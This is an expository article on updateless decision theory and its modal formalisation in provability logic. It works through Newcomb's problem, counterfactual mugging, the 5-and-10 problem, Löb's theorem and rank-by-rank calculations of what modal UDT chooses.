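# Modal updateless decision theory and reflective oracles

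## Choosing as a program inside the world: the problems and the logic

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent should pick the policy with the highest expected value, calculated before taking any observation into account. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. The theory developed in 2009 in discussions on the internet forum LessWrong about how to choose in a world that contains predictions, simulations or copies of the chooser. Its first statements did not define what it means for an outcome to follow from a choice that the agent may never make. Two later formalisms address this. Modal UDT defines "follows from" as provability in arithmetic and represents both the agent and the world as sentences of a modal logic. Reflective oracles keep probabilities and let a program query the output probabilities of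 programs that use the same oracle.

### Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging

William Newcomb devised the older of the two standard test cases, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophy in 1969. In Isaacs and Levinstein's version, from *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A highly reliable predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the chooser would take only that box.

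Under causal decision theory, an agent should judge each action by its effects. The prediction has already been made, so the contents of the opaque box are fixed, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever they are. A causal agent therefore takes both. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should judge each action by the value it expects on the supposition that it takes that action. As Oesterheld and Conitzer explain, an agent can expect about $1 million if it takes only the opaque box and about $1,000 if it takes both. With a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time, the expected values are $990,000 and $11,000, and taking one box has the higher expected value as long as the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 per cent. An updateless agent also takes one box, because it treats the prediction as depending on how it chooses.

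Causal theorists know that agents who follow their theory leave with less money, and many do not accept this as an objection. *On Functional Decision Theory* defends their verdict even for a variant in which both boxes are transparent. It argues that taking both is rational because it guarantees an extra $1,000, although almost everyone who irrationally takes one box ends up with a million. Causal theorists judge an act by what it adds to a situation already in place, while their opponents judge it by how well agents disposed to act that way do. UDT uses the second standard, and no theorem about UDT can settle whether that standard is the right one.

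Counterfactual mugging pulls the two standards further apart, since here the updateless chooser parts company with the evidential one as well. Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, imagines Omega, a perfectly honest predictor, who has tossed a fair coin. It came up tails, and Omega asks for $100. Had it come up heads, Omega would have paid out $10,000, but only to someone who would have handed over the $100 on tails. The chooser hears about the arrangement only after the toss, so there is no chance to sign a contract beforehand, and the game will never recur. Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

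½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950,

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying costs $100 and buys nothing at all.

The causal chooser refuses because its payment cannot cause anything good. The evidential chooser also refuses, because it has seen the coin land tails and, given tails, it won't receive the $10,000 whatever it does. The updateless chooser pays because, according to LessWrong's wiki entry *Counterfactual mugging*, its decision influences both the heads branch and the tails branch.

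The two refusals depend on when the agent can commit to paying. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* treats Omega's prediction as a copy that Omega makes of the agent at a definite moment. A causal agent that can bind itself before that moment promises to pay, because the copy will inherit the promise. Once the copy exists, the causal agent refuses, even if it hasn't yet seen the coin. An evidential agent that regards its choice as strongly correlated with the copy's will promise to pay at any time before it sees the coin. Both refusals also assume that the agent is sure it is not the copy inside Omega's prediction. An agent that thinks it might be the copy may have ordinary causal or evidential reasons to pay.

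Whether updateless reasoning favors paying Omega depends on the prior, the probabilities the agent starts from. A commenter under Nesov's post illustrated this with a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to exactly those agents who would refuse Omega. If the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only while p is below about 0.33. In the standard problem, Omega's game is given and No-mega has almost no probability.

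### Choosing an action and choosing a policy

An agent is dynamically inconsistent when what it wants to commit to differs from what it will do, as when it would bind itself to pay but refuses if left unbound. An updateless agent avoids this conflict by acting as it would have committed itself to act. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that this can only help. A policy can specify any response to observations, so an agent that selects policies can always imitate one that conditions on what it sees, but not vice versa. The claim is true only if "help" refers to expected value under the prior. In the tails branch, the agent that pays is $100 poorer than the one that refuses, and it knows this when it pays.

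Wei Dai published the idea on 13 August 2009, five months after Nesov's problem. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009) does not yet use the word "updateless", as the *Timeline of decision theory* records. Dai presents it as a synthesis of ideas from the forum, written because a related theory by Eliezer Yudkowsky remained unpublished. He asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm S that can read its own source code and must return an output when given an input X, which contains all its memories and sense data. If S returns Y on input X, then every program that calls S with X gets Y, as does every program that calls a logically equivalent algorithm S′ with X. The physical universe can be regarded as another program, with S inside it. S therefore works out how the programs it cares about would run for each output Y it could return, and returns the output whose consequences it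 prefers. It never rules out the programs that conflict with X.

Dai writes counterfactual mugging as such a program but swaps the sides of the coin, so Omega asks for money on heads. The agent starts with $100. If its policy is to pay, it ends with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. If its policy is to refuse, it ends with $100 either way, so paying is again better by $4,950 on average.

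An updateless agent can still use evidence, as Dai's urn example shows. An urn holds five red and five white balls, and before each draw the agent must state the probability that the next ball is red, with a logarithmic score for accuracy. The best policy is to answer with the share of red balls among those left, which is also what a Bayesian who updates on each draw would answer. The agent's policy takes the history of draws as an input, but the agent still judges policies over all the worlds it started with, including those the draws have ruled out.

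McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, turns the proposal into a definition. Let E stand for a full list of execution histories, one for each program the agent cares about, and V(E) for the value of that list. Let M(X, Y, E) be the probability that E would occur if the algorithm returned Y on input X. UDT 1.0, on receiving X, returns the Y that maximizes

Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · V(E).

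The agent does not update in this formula, but it still chooses one output at a time, for the input it has just received. In February 2010 Dai found that this can fail when several instances of the agent, with different inputs, have to coordinate. LessWrong's page gives an example in which someone flips a coin, shows it to the agent and lets it choose between $10 and $20, but also simulates what it would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two answers differ. Suppose the agent sees heads and believes, with probability q, that its tails counterpart answers "$10". Then "$10" is worth 10q and "$20" is worth 20(1 − q), so UDT 1.0 chooses $10 for any q above two thirds. Its counterpart reasons the same way and also chooses $10, which makes the pessimistic belief correct.

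UDT 1.1 evaluates whole mappings f from inputs to outputs. It maximizes

Σ_E M(f, E) · V(E)

once, without consulting the input, and then looks up f(X). In the coin game there are four mappings: "$20 on both" is worth $20, "$10 on both" is worth $10, and the two mixed ones are worth nothing. UDT 1.1 always collects $20.

Selecting policies is only one of two differences between UDT and causal choice. In Newcomb's problem the agent observes nothing before it acts, so a policy is the same thing as an action, and a causal agent that selects policies still takes both boxes. Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer who already has a copy of the agent's original source code and uses it to predict the agent's behavior before deciding whether to strike. A causal agent that selects policies pays this blackmailer, because it regards the predicted copy as causally cut off from itself. The second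 difference is that UDT treats the choice as determining the output of an algorithm, and therefore the output of every instance of that algorithm, wherever it runs. Dai's formulas represent this dependence with a function M, which he calls "mathematical intuition", but they leave M unspecified.

### A universe that calls the agent

Suppose the world is a deterministic program U() that returns an outcome, and the agent is a program A() that U calls. Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that simply runs the agent, then looks like this:

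```
def U():
    if A() == 1: box = 1000000     # the prediction
    else:        box = 0
    if A() == 1: return box        # the choice: one box
    else:        return box + 1000 # the choice: both boxes
```

The program calls A twice, and since A is deterministic, both calls return the same value. Two of the four combinations that the story seems to allow, an empty opaque box for a one-boxer and $1,001,000 for a two-boxer, therefore never occur. If A() = 1 then U() = 1,000,000, and if A() = 2 then U() = 1,000. Someone who knows the source code can derive both implications without knowing which value A returns.

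The agent A can know the source code of the universe U, including its own, because a technique called quining lets a program contain a description of its own text. A can therefore reason about both U and itself. Soares and Fallenstein point out that nobody has to tell the agent where in the universe it is, or which other programs are copies of it. If the universe contains a disguised copy, any proof of "if A() = 1 then U() = 1,000,000" has to account for that copy, so the agent only needs to search for proofs. Modal UDT is a precise version of such an agent, which takes an action that provably implies the best outcome.

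Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast this situation with that of someone playing a video game. The player is outside the game, which is a function from button presses to pictures, and can choose well by comparing the function's outputs for different inputs. U() takes no input and has only one result, and A's action is part of the computation that produces it. A therefore needs a substitute for the function, and the candidate is the set of implications that A can prove.

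### Five dollars or ten

The 5-and-10 problem shows how delicate that candidate is. The agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and money is all that matters:

```
def U():
    if A() == 10: return 10
    if A() == 5:  return 5
```

Taking the $10 is obviously better than taking the $5. But suppose the agent A is a program that takes the $10. Then "A() = 5" is false, and in ordinary logic a false statement implies everything. So "if A() = 5 then U() = 5" is true, but so are "if A() = 5 then U() = 0" and "if A() = 5 then U() = 1,000,000". If the agent can prove that it will not take the $5, it can prove all three, and the logic does not distinguish the sensible one from the others.

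Conditional probability does not help directly. The probability of an outcome given A() = 5 is a ratio whose denominator is the probability that A() = 5, so if the agent is certain that A() is not 5, the ratio is 0/0. A little randomness in the agent's behaviour makes the ratio defined, but it may be misleading. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that takes its best action only when cosmic rays have struck its hardware. Conditioning on that action means assuming the agent has been damaged, which makes the action look worse than it is.

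One could hope that an agent never knows its own action before acting. For a deterministic program that reads its own source code there is no guarantee of that, because its output is a mathematical fact like any other and may have a proof. Demski and Garrabrant give an example in which the danger is real. Their agent looks for proofs of sentences of the form

[A() = 5 → U() = x] and [A() = 10 → U() = y],

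with x and y taken from 0, 5 and 10. If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. The five is worth less, so one expects the search to come up empty. In fact, if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the five. The explanation is a theorem about provability.

### Peano arithmetic and the logic of provability

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers, with axioms for zero, successor, addition and multiplication, and a principle of induction. Numbers can encode formulas, proofs and programs, so PA can express claims about all three, such as "program A outputs 5" or "some number encodes a proof of X in PA". The second claim is written □X. The symbols ⊤ and ⊥ stand for a trivially true and a trivially false sentence, and ⊢ X means that the theory under discussion proves X.

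⊢ X is a fact about PA, whereas □X is a sentence in the language of PA. If PA proves X, then some finite proof exists, PA can check it, and so PA proves □X. PA's theorems are true, so □X → X is true for every X, but for most X PA does not prove it, and this is why the 5-and-10 agent fails.

Gödel-Löb provability logic (GL) isolates the part of PA that concerns □. Its formulas consist of propositional variables, the usual connectives and the box. Its axioms are all propositional tautologies and every instance of

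- □(A → B) → (□A → □B), so that whatever follows provably from provable things is provable;
- □(□A → A) → □A, which is Löb's theorem as an axiom.

The two rules are to infer B from A and A → B, and to infer □A when A is a theorem. The principle □A → □□A is derivable. The logic does not and cannot include the formula □A → A.

One can often work with GL without using its axioms. *A primer on provability logic*, an introduction for people working on UDT, recommends relying on two facts that connect GL to PA. GL is sound, meaning that if GL proves a formula, PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing its variables with arithmetical sentences. GL is also complete, meaning that if PA proves every such sentence, GL proves the formula. One can therefore show that a formula is a theorem of GL by arguing that PA proves all of these sentences. Unlike PA, GL is decidable, so an algorithm can determine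 whether any given formula is a theorem. The problem is PSPACE-complete, however, so long formulas may take impractically long to check.

Provability logic entered this area of decision theory through games between programs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) studies agents that read each other's source code and cooperate exactly when they can prove certain statements about each other. It presents provability as a framework for asking how an opponent would respond to one's own action. Two of its contributors wrote a program that computes the outcome of any match between such agents. Vladimir Slepnev then proposed treating UDT the same way.

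### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 states that if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P. PA can therefore prove "if P is provable in PA, then P is true" only for statements P that it also proves.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence. By the diagonal lemma, the arithmetical counterpart of quining, there is a sentence S for which PA proves

S ↔ (□S → P).

Assume that PA proves □P → P. Then PA also proves each of these lines:

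1. S → (□S → P), which is half of the equivalence.
2. □S → (□□S → □P), from line 1 by putting a box in front of it and distributing the box over the arrows.
3. □S → □P, because □S implies □□S.
4. □S → P, from line 3 and the assumption □P → P.
5. S, because line 4 is the right-hand side of the equivalence.
6. □S, because PA has just proved S.
7. P, from lines 4 and 6.

PA can carry out this whole argument about itself, and the result is the axiom □(□P → P) → □P.

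Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem where P is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which states that PA does not prove a contradiction, i.e. that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves ¬□⊥, then PA proves ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

An agent that acts on proofs might reason that if it can prove it won't take the five, then it won't take it. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this conditional only if it already proves that the agent won't take the five. So an agent confined to PA cannot assume in general that its future proofs are right and then decide what to prove.

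### Sentences defined by what is provable about them

An agent that acts on proofs about itself has a circular definition. It takes the five if and only if PA proves a certain statement, which itself mentions whether the agent takes the five. Some circular definitions have no solution, such as A ↔ ¬A, and some have too many, such as A ↔ A, which every sentence satisfies. GL rules out both problems when the defining formula F(p) is modalized in p, meaning that p occurs in it only inside boxes. The truth of F(p) then depends on what PA can prove about p and never directly on whether p is true. The formulas □p and ¬□(p → q) are modalized in p, but p ∧ □p is not.

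By the fixed-point theorem, if F(p) is modalized in p, then GL proves H ↔ F(H) for some formula H that does not contain p. This H is unique up to provable equivalence. The same holds for a system of equations p₁ ↔ F₁(p₁, …, pₙ), …, pₙ ↔ Fₙ(p₁, …, pₙ), provided every Fᵢ is modalized in all of the variables.

Uniqueness is a short consequence of Löb's theorem. Let I and J both be solutions, so that I ↔ F(I) and J ↔ F(J) are provable. Since F looks at its argument only through boxes, the provable equivalence of I and J is enough to make F(I) and F(J) agree:

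□(I ↔ J) → (F(I) ↔ F(J)).

Replacing F(I) with I and F(J) with J turns this into □(I ↔ J) → (I ↔ J), and Löb's theorem then gives I ↔ J. The argument also works when I and J are arbitrary sentences of arithmetic, which is the form that matters for agents. Two programmers may write the same agent in different languages, with different tricks for self-reference, but if both programs provably satisfy the same modalized definition, PA proves that they act alike.

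There is also a procedure for finding the solution. When F(p) has the form □G(p), the solution is □G(⊤), which replaces p with ⊤ inside the box. Other cases reduce to this one. A comment thread under *A primer on provability logic* shows how to solve systems of equations by solving the first for p₁, substituting the result into the rest, and continuing. A computer can carry out all of these steps.

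The sentence A defined by A ↔ □A is equivalent to its own provability. The recipe gives □⊤, which is provable, so A is true. Löb's theorem gives the same result, because half of the definition is □A → A, and PA therefore proves A. This is counterintuitive because the definition seems to fit equally well with A being false and unprovable.

The recipe also applies to A ↔ ¬□A, which makes A equivalent to its own unprovability. If q stands for □A, then A is ¬q, and q satisfies q ↔ □¬q. The recipe gives □¬⊤ for q, that is, □⊥, so A is ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. To check this directly, we need to show that ¬□⊥ is equivalent to ¬□¬□⊥, or, with the outer negations removed, that □⊥ is equivalent to □¬□⊥. The left side implies the right because a contradiction proves everything, and the right implies the left by Löb's axiom with ⊥ for A. If PA is consistent, the sentence is true and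 PA cannot prove it.

With this machinery the strange behaviour of Demski and Garrabrant's agent takes a few lines to derive. Give the agent an unlimited search, and write f for "A() = 5". Then "A() = 10" is ¬f, "U() = 5" is equivalent to f, "U() = 10" is equivalent to ¬f, and "U() = 0" is equivalent to ⊥. The agent takes the five if PA proves its target sentence for some x greater than y, which leaves three cases:

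| x | y | Target sentence | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | (f → f) ∧ (¬f → ⊥) | f |
| 10 | 0 | (f → ¬f) ∧ (¬f → ⊥) | ⊥ |
| 10 | 5 | (f → ¬f) ∧ (¬f → f) | ⊥ |

So f is equivalent to □f ∨ □⊥. Since □⊥ implies □f, this simplifies to f ↔ □f, which says that f is equivalent to its own provability, and f is true. The agent takes the $5 because it finds a proof that taking the $10 would yield nothing. The proved statement is correct, because the agent does not take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Searching longer does not help, because it makes the agent more certain to find the proof.

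The program fails partly because it treats its two actions differently. Suppose their roles are swapped, so that the agent takes the ten if it proves the target sentence for some y greater than x and otherwise takes the five. The sensible pair, x = 5 and y = 10, now qualifies. Its target sentence is (f → f) ∧ (¬f → ¬f), a tautology, so the agent takes the $10. If an agent instead treats both actions alike, acting on the first proof it finds and taking the action with the higher payoff in the proved sentence, its choice depends on the order in which it searches.

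## How modal UDT chooses an action

Modal UDT first looks for a proof that some action leads to the best outcome, then for a proof that some action leads to the second-best outcome, and so on. It takes the action from the first proof it finds. The agent in the 5-and-10 problem took the $5 because it had proved something bad about the $10. Modal UDT never rejects an action for that reason, because it uses a proof about an action only as a reason to take it.

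### From a halting oracle to provability logic

The agent descends from a program that Vladimir Slepnev described in December 2011 in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, where he credits the basic idea to Vladimir Nesov and himself. A halting oracle is an idealised device that reports whether any ordinary program halts. It can also settle whether a statement is provable, when given a program that goes through all proofs in turn and halts if it finds a proof of the statement. No real computer contains such a device, but using one removed the need for an arbitrary limit on the length of the proofs that agents in earlier models searched. Nothing in the universe program determined that limit, but without it an agent could find a spurious proof before the sensible one and act on it.

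Slepnev's agent chooses an action in three steps. It first takes any action that it can prove it does not take, which is called the chicken rule. It then looks, for each action a, for a value u such that PA proves "if A() = a then U() = u", and it gives up if some action has no such value. Finally, it takes the action with the highest value. In Newcomb's problem, PA derives the correct value of each action from the source code of U alone, and it cannot prove a second value for either action. If PA proved two values for the same action, it would also prove that the agent does not take that action. The chicken rule would then make the agent take it, so PA would have proved a falsehood. The agent therefore compares the correct values and takes one box.

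In 2014 Slepnev rebuilt the agent inside GL in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*. The simplest version has one action sentence A, one outcome sentence O and the definition

A ↔ □(A → O).

The agent does A if and only if A provably leads to O. Slepnev illustrates this in *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals* with an offer of chocolate, where A means that the agent answers "yes" and O means that it gets the chocolate. If "yes" earns the chocolate, O is equivalent to A. The definition becomes A ↔ □(A → A), so A is true and the agent gets the chocolate. If "no" earns the chocolate, O is equivalent to ¬A. Since A → ¬A is equivalent to ¬A, the definition becomes A ↔ □¬A, and its solution is □⊥, as the previous section showed. PA is consistent, so □⊥ is false, and the agent answers "no" and gets the chocolate. If neither answer earns the chocolate,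 O is ⊥, the solution is again □⊥, and the agent answers "no".

Benja Fallenstein wrote a tutorial, *From halting oracles to modal logic*, to show that the program with an oracle and the formula of GL describe the same agent. Its example is a universe that returns 10 if the agent takes action a1 and 5 otherwise. The agent asks its oracle whether PA proves that a1 leads to 10, and takes a1 if so and a2 if not. If a stands for "A() = a1" and u for "U() = 10", PA proves u ↔ a from the universe's source code and a ↔ □(a → u) from the agent's. Together these give a ↔ □(a → a), whose right side is modalized in a and which has the solution ⊤. Because fixed points are unique, PA proves that the long arithmetical sentence "A() = a1" is equivalent to ⊤, and the agent takes a1.

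The same procedure works for any program that uses its oracle only to check whether certain sentences about itself and its universe are provable. One translates the source code into modal equations and solves them in GL. Because the solution is unique, it describes what the program does. GL is decidable, so an ordinary computer can work out what the agent chooses, even though the agent needs an oracle to run. Slepnev adds that programs that search all proofs up to a fixed size are "almost" equivalent to the oracle version.

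### Universes, agents, problems and theories

Fallenstein sketched general definitions of a decision theory and a decision problem in a comment under *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* and later made them precise. There are four definitions.

- A **modal universe** is a list of formulas U₁, …, Uₙ without variables, of which GL proves that exactly one is true. Uⱼ means that outcome j occurs. The outcomes run from best to worst, and outcomes that are equally good share a formula.
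- A **modal agent** is a list A₁, …, Aₘ of the same kind, where Aᵢ means that the agent takes action i.
- A **modal decision problem** is a universe with a gap where the agent belongs. It consists of formulas P₁(a), …, Pₙ(a) in the variables a₁, …, aₘ, and it becomes a universe when the formulas of an agent replace the variables.
- A **modal decision theory** is an agent with a gap where the universe belongs. It consists of formulas T₁(u), …, Tₘ(u) in the variables u₁, …, uₙ, and it becomes an agent when the formulas of a universe replace the variables. Each uⱼ may occur only inside boxes.

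The last definition lets the agent mention the universe only inside boxes, but the definition of a problem doesn't restrict how the universe mentions the agent in this way. A universe program can call the agent and use its answer, as Newcomb's predictor does. If the agent could also call the universe, the calls would never end and neither program would return anything. The agent can still reason about the universe by using what is provable about it, which is what the boxes express in modal logic.

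Without the restriction, some combinations of decision theory and problem would have no result and others would have several. In Newcomb's problem, an agent whose formula used the universe directly might follow the rule "take one box exactly when the opaque box is full". Both one-boxing and two-boxing are consistent with that rule, while neither is consistent with the rule "take one box exactly when the opaque box is empty". *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* identifies the same problem in earlier work on strategies that respond directly to each other's output, where many interesting cases have several fixed points or none.

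The general argument takes one substitution. Put the problem's formulas into the theory's formulas, so that Tᵢ(u) becomes Tᵢ(P(a)). The problem may use the variables a₁, …, aₘ outside boxes, but every Pⱼ(a) now stands inside a box of the theory, and therefore so does every aᵢ. The fixed-point theorem then supplies formulas A₁, …, Aₘ for which GL proves

Aᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(P(A)) for every i,

and these are unique up to provable equivalence. Substituting them into the problem gives the universe, Uⱼ = Pⱼ(A). So every decision theory takes exactly one action in every decision problem with matching numbers of actions and outcomes, and exactly one outcome follows.

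### The search and its formula

Modal UDT is the decision theory that carries out this search:

```
for each outcome j, from best to worst:
    for each action i, in a fixed order:
        if PA proves "A_i -> U_j":
            take action i and stop
take the default action
```

The order of the actions and the default action can be chosen freely. The first provable implication determines the action, and the default is used only when no action provably leads to any outcome. Slepnev's 2014 version first collects all the provable implications and then picks the one with the best outcome, which gives the same result. His 2011 agent looked for one value per action, whereas modal UDT considers everything that PA proves about each action and therefore doesn't need the chicken rule.

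For two actions and two outcomes, the search examines the implications in the order

A₁ → U₁, A₂ → U₁, A₁ → U₂, A₂ → U₂.

If action 2 is the default, the agent is

A₁ ↔ □(A₁ → U₁) ∨ [□(A₁ → U₂) ∧ ¬□(A₂ → U₁)],

A₂ ↔ ¬A₁.

The agent takes action 1 exactly when action 1 provably leads to the better outcome, or when it provably leads to the worse one and neither action provably leads to the better one. The bracket leaves out ¬□(A₁ → U₁) because the formula is already true whenever □(A₁ → U₁) is. The formula also leaves out A₂ → U₂ because, if the search gets that far, the agent takes action 2 whether or not it finds a proof.

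With more actions and outcomes, the formula is longer but has the same form. Aᵢ is true if, for some j, the implication Aᵢ → Uⱼ is provable and no implication earlier in the search is. The default action is also true if none of the m × n implications is provable. These formulas contain the agent's actions as well as the universe, but only inside boxes, so the fixed-point theorem can eliminate the actions and leave formulas in only u₁, …, uₙ, as the definition of a decision theory requires.

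### Computing a choice rank by rank

There is a way to solve such equations by hand. Picture an endless row of worlds with the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The number of a world is its rank, and each world "sees" all the worlds of lower rank. Every sentence of GL without variables has a truth value at every rank, according to two rules:

- "and", "not" and "implies" work within each rank as in ordinary logic;
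- □X is true at rank n if X is true at every rank below n.

No other world is accessible from rank 0, so every sentence that begins with a box is true there, including □⊥. At rank 1, □⊥ is false, because ⊥ is false at rank 0, but □□⊥ is true. As the rank rises, a sentence's truth value eventually stops changing, and the final value is its truth value in arithmetic. A sentence is provable in PA if it is true at every rank.

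Rank 0 thus represents the supposition that PA is inconsistent and proves everything. Rank 1 represents the supposition that PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, and higher ranks represent weaker failures of the same kind. All these suppositions are false, but each rank removes one more error, so the eventual value is the true one. The ranks also measure how much a proof needs to assume. Let □^ℓ be ℓ boxes in a row, and let PA+ℓ be PA with the added axiom ¬□^ℓ⊥. This axiom is false below rank ℓ and true at all other ranks, so PA+ℓ proves exactly the sentences that are true from rank ℓ onwards.

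The method suits circular definitions because a modalized definition determines the value at each rank from the values at lower ranks. If A is defined by A ↔ □A, then A is true at rank 0, therefore at rank 1, and so on, which makes it provable. If A is defined by A ↔ ¬□A, then A is false at rank 0, because □A is true there. This failure makes □A false, and therefore A true, at every higher rank. So A is true but not provable in PA. Both results agree with the solutions in the previous section.

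The calculation can stop once two neighbouring ranks have the same pattern of true and false boxed sentences, because all later ranks then have that pattern too. A boxed sentence, meaning one that begins with a box, can change from true to false as the rank rises but can never change back, because it is true at a rank only if the sentence inside the box is true at every lower rank. The pattern for an equation with k different boxed sentences therefore changes at most k times. The method is a special case of Kripke semantics, the standard way to interpret modal logics, which *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* names as the way to compute what modal agents do.

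### Five or ten dollars, rank by rank

In this example of the 5-and-10 problem, modal UDT tries "take the five" before "take the ten". The better outcome is $10 and the worse one is $5. The middle columns of the table list the implications in the order the agent checks them and show whether each counts as provable at a given rank.

| Rank | five → $10 | ten → $10 | five → $5 | ten → $5 | Action | Outcome |
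|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes | five | $5 |
| 1 | no | yes | yes | yes | ten | $10 |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | no | ten | $10 |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | no | ten | $10 |

At rank 0 everything counts as provable, including the claim that taking the five leads to $10. The agent checks this claim first, so it takes the five, but it gets only $5. The claim is therefore false at rank 0 and no longer counts as provable from rank 1 on. The next implication in the search, "ten → $10", is true at every rank, so the agent takes the ten from rank 1 on. Ranks 2 and 3 have the same pattern, so nothing changes after that, and the agent's actual action is to take the ten.

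The formula gives the same answer. If f stands for "the agent takes the five", the better outcome is ¬f and the worse one is f, and the definition reduces to

f ↔ □(f → ¬f) ∨ [□(f → f) ∧ ¬□(¬f → ¬f)].

The bracketed part is false, because ¬f → ¬f is a tautology and therefore provable. This leaves f ↔ □¬f, whose solution is □⊥, so f is true at rank 0 and false at every other rank. The agent therefore takes the ten. PA+1 can prove this, but PA cannot, because a proof in PA would also show that PA is consistent.

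Demski and Garrabrant's agent also takes the five at rank 0, but because it relies on the claim that taking the five leads to $5 and taking the ten leads to nothing. Taking the five makes both parts true at rank 0, the second because the agent does not take the ten. The claim therefore still counts as provable at rank 1, so the agent takes the five again, and the same happens at every later rank. A mistakenly low estimate of an action can confirm itself by keeping the agent from taking that action, whereas modal UDT acts on a mistakenly high estimate, and the outcome then refutes it.

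### Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent

Slepnev writes Newcomb's problem as equations between sentences. A means that the agent takes one box, P that the predictor expects this, B₁ that the agent gets the $1,000, and B₂ that it gets the $1,000,000. The predictor runs the agent, so its forecast is simply the agent's action:

P ↔ A, B₁ ↔ ¬A, B₂ ↔ P.

There are four conceivable outcomes. The best is $1,001,000, when B₁ and B₂ are both true, followed by $1,000,000, $1,000 and nothing. The equations exclude the first and the last, but modal UDT does not know this in advance and begins with the best outcome on its list. If it tries one-boxing before two-boxing, the ranks look like this:

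| Rank | one box → $1,001,000 | two boxes → $1,001,000 | one box → $1,000,000 | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | yes | yes | one box | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | no | yes | yes | two boxes | $1,000 |
| 2 | no | no | yes | one box | $1,000,000 |
| 3 | no | no | yes | one box | $1,000,000 |

At rank 0, the implication "if the agent takes one box, it gets everything" counts as provable, so the agent takes one box, but it gets only $1,000,000. At rank 1, the same implication for two boxes still counts as provable, because the agent did not take two boxes at rank 0. The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. From rank 2 on, neither implication counts as provable. The search stops at the next implication, which follows from the equations themselves, and the agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000, as Slepnev reports. The sentence "the agent takes one box" is true at rank 0, false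 at rank 1 and true from rank 2 on, so it is equivalent to □⊥ ∨ ¬□□⊥. PA+2 proves the sentence, but PA and PA+1 do not.

If the list contained only the two possible outcomes, this would be the 5-and-10 problem with larger sums, since one action leads to the better outcome and the other to the worse. The predictor makes no difference because its forecast, P, is the same sentence as the agent's action, A, so substituting A for P eliminates it.

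Both tables follow a pattern that holds for any problem in which the universe's formulas use the agent's actions but contain no boxes. If no action achieves the best outcome on the list, the agent takes action 1 at rank 0, action 2 at rank 1, and so on, each time because the implication from that action to the best outcome has not failed at any lower rank. After m ranks it has taken each of its m actions once, so every false implication has failed at some rank and only the correct ones still count as provable. The agent therefore takes the best action from rank m onwards. If some action does achieve the best outcome, the agent keeps taking the first such action once it reaches it.

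In modal UDT, an "action" can be a whole policy, and an "outcome" can be a probability. Slepnev shows this with the absent-minded driver, who must continue at the first of two identical intersections and exit at the second to get home, but can't remember which one he is at. He sees a fresh coin toss at each. His policy fixes what he does on heads and on tails, so there are four policies. There are also four equally likely pairs of tosses, and Slepnev ranks outcomes by how many of those pairs get the driver home. Always continuing and always exiting both fail for all four pairs. Continuing on heads and exiting on tails succeeds only if the first toss is heads and the second is tails, and the reverse policy succeeds only if the first is tails and the second is heads. Modal UDT searches for a policy that provably succeeds for all four pairs, then for three, then for two, and finds none. It then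 chooses the first policy that provably succeeds for one. With "always continue" listed first, that policy is to continue on heads and exit on tails, which gets the driver home a quarter of the time.

### Why spurious proofs do no harm here

A proof is spurious if it shows that an action leads to some outcome only because the agent does not take that action. *Spurious Counterfactuals*, a short LessWrong entry, restricts the term to the dangerous cases, in which the proof makes an action look worse than it is and exists because the agent avoids that action. Modal UDT can encounter proofs that make an untaken action look better than it is, which are spurious in the wider sense.

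Slepnev at first claimed that the agent's design made all spurious implications unprovable. Fallenstein showed in the comments under *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* that this claim was too strong. Suppose that the agent in the 5-and-10 problem tries the ten before the five. At rank 0 it meets "ten → $10" first, takes the ten and gets $10. The implication remains true at every later rank, so the agent always takes the ten. PA therefore proves that the agent takes the ten and not the five, which implies both "five → $5" and the spurious "five → $10". The spurious implication does no harm, because the agent already gets the best outcome. Slepnev accepted the correction, and the post now claims only that spurious implications never lead to a worse outcome.

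Fallenstein's own version is that the agent either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious proofs. Suppose PA proves that the agent does not take action k. A false statement implies everything, so PA also proves that if the agent takes k, it gets the best outcome on the list. The search therefore ends while it is still looking for an action that leads to the best outcome. It ends at k or at an earlier action in the order, and the agent takes that action, which PA has proved leads to the best outcome. PA proves only truths, so the agent gets that outcome, and the action it takes is not k.

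If the agent gets anything less than the best outcome on its list, then PA does not rule out any of its actions. If PA can also derive from the universe which outcome each action leads to, as it can in Newcomb's problem, then it proves exactly one outcome for each action, because proving two different outcomes for the same action would rule that action out. The search therefore picks the action whose actual outcome is best. So a spurious proof cannot make the agent choose a worse action, whether or not the agent gets the best outcome on its list.

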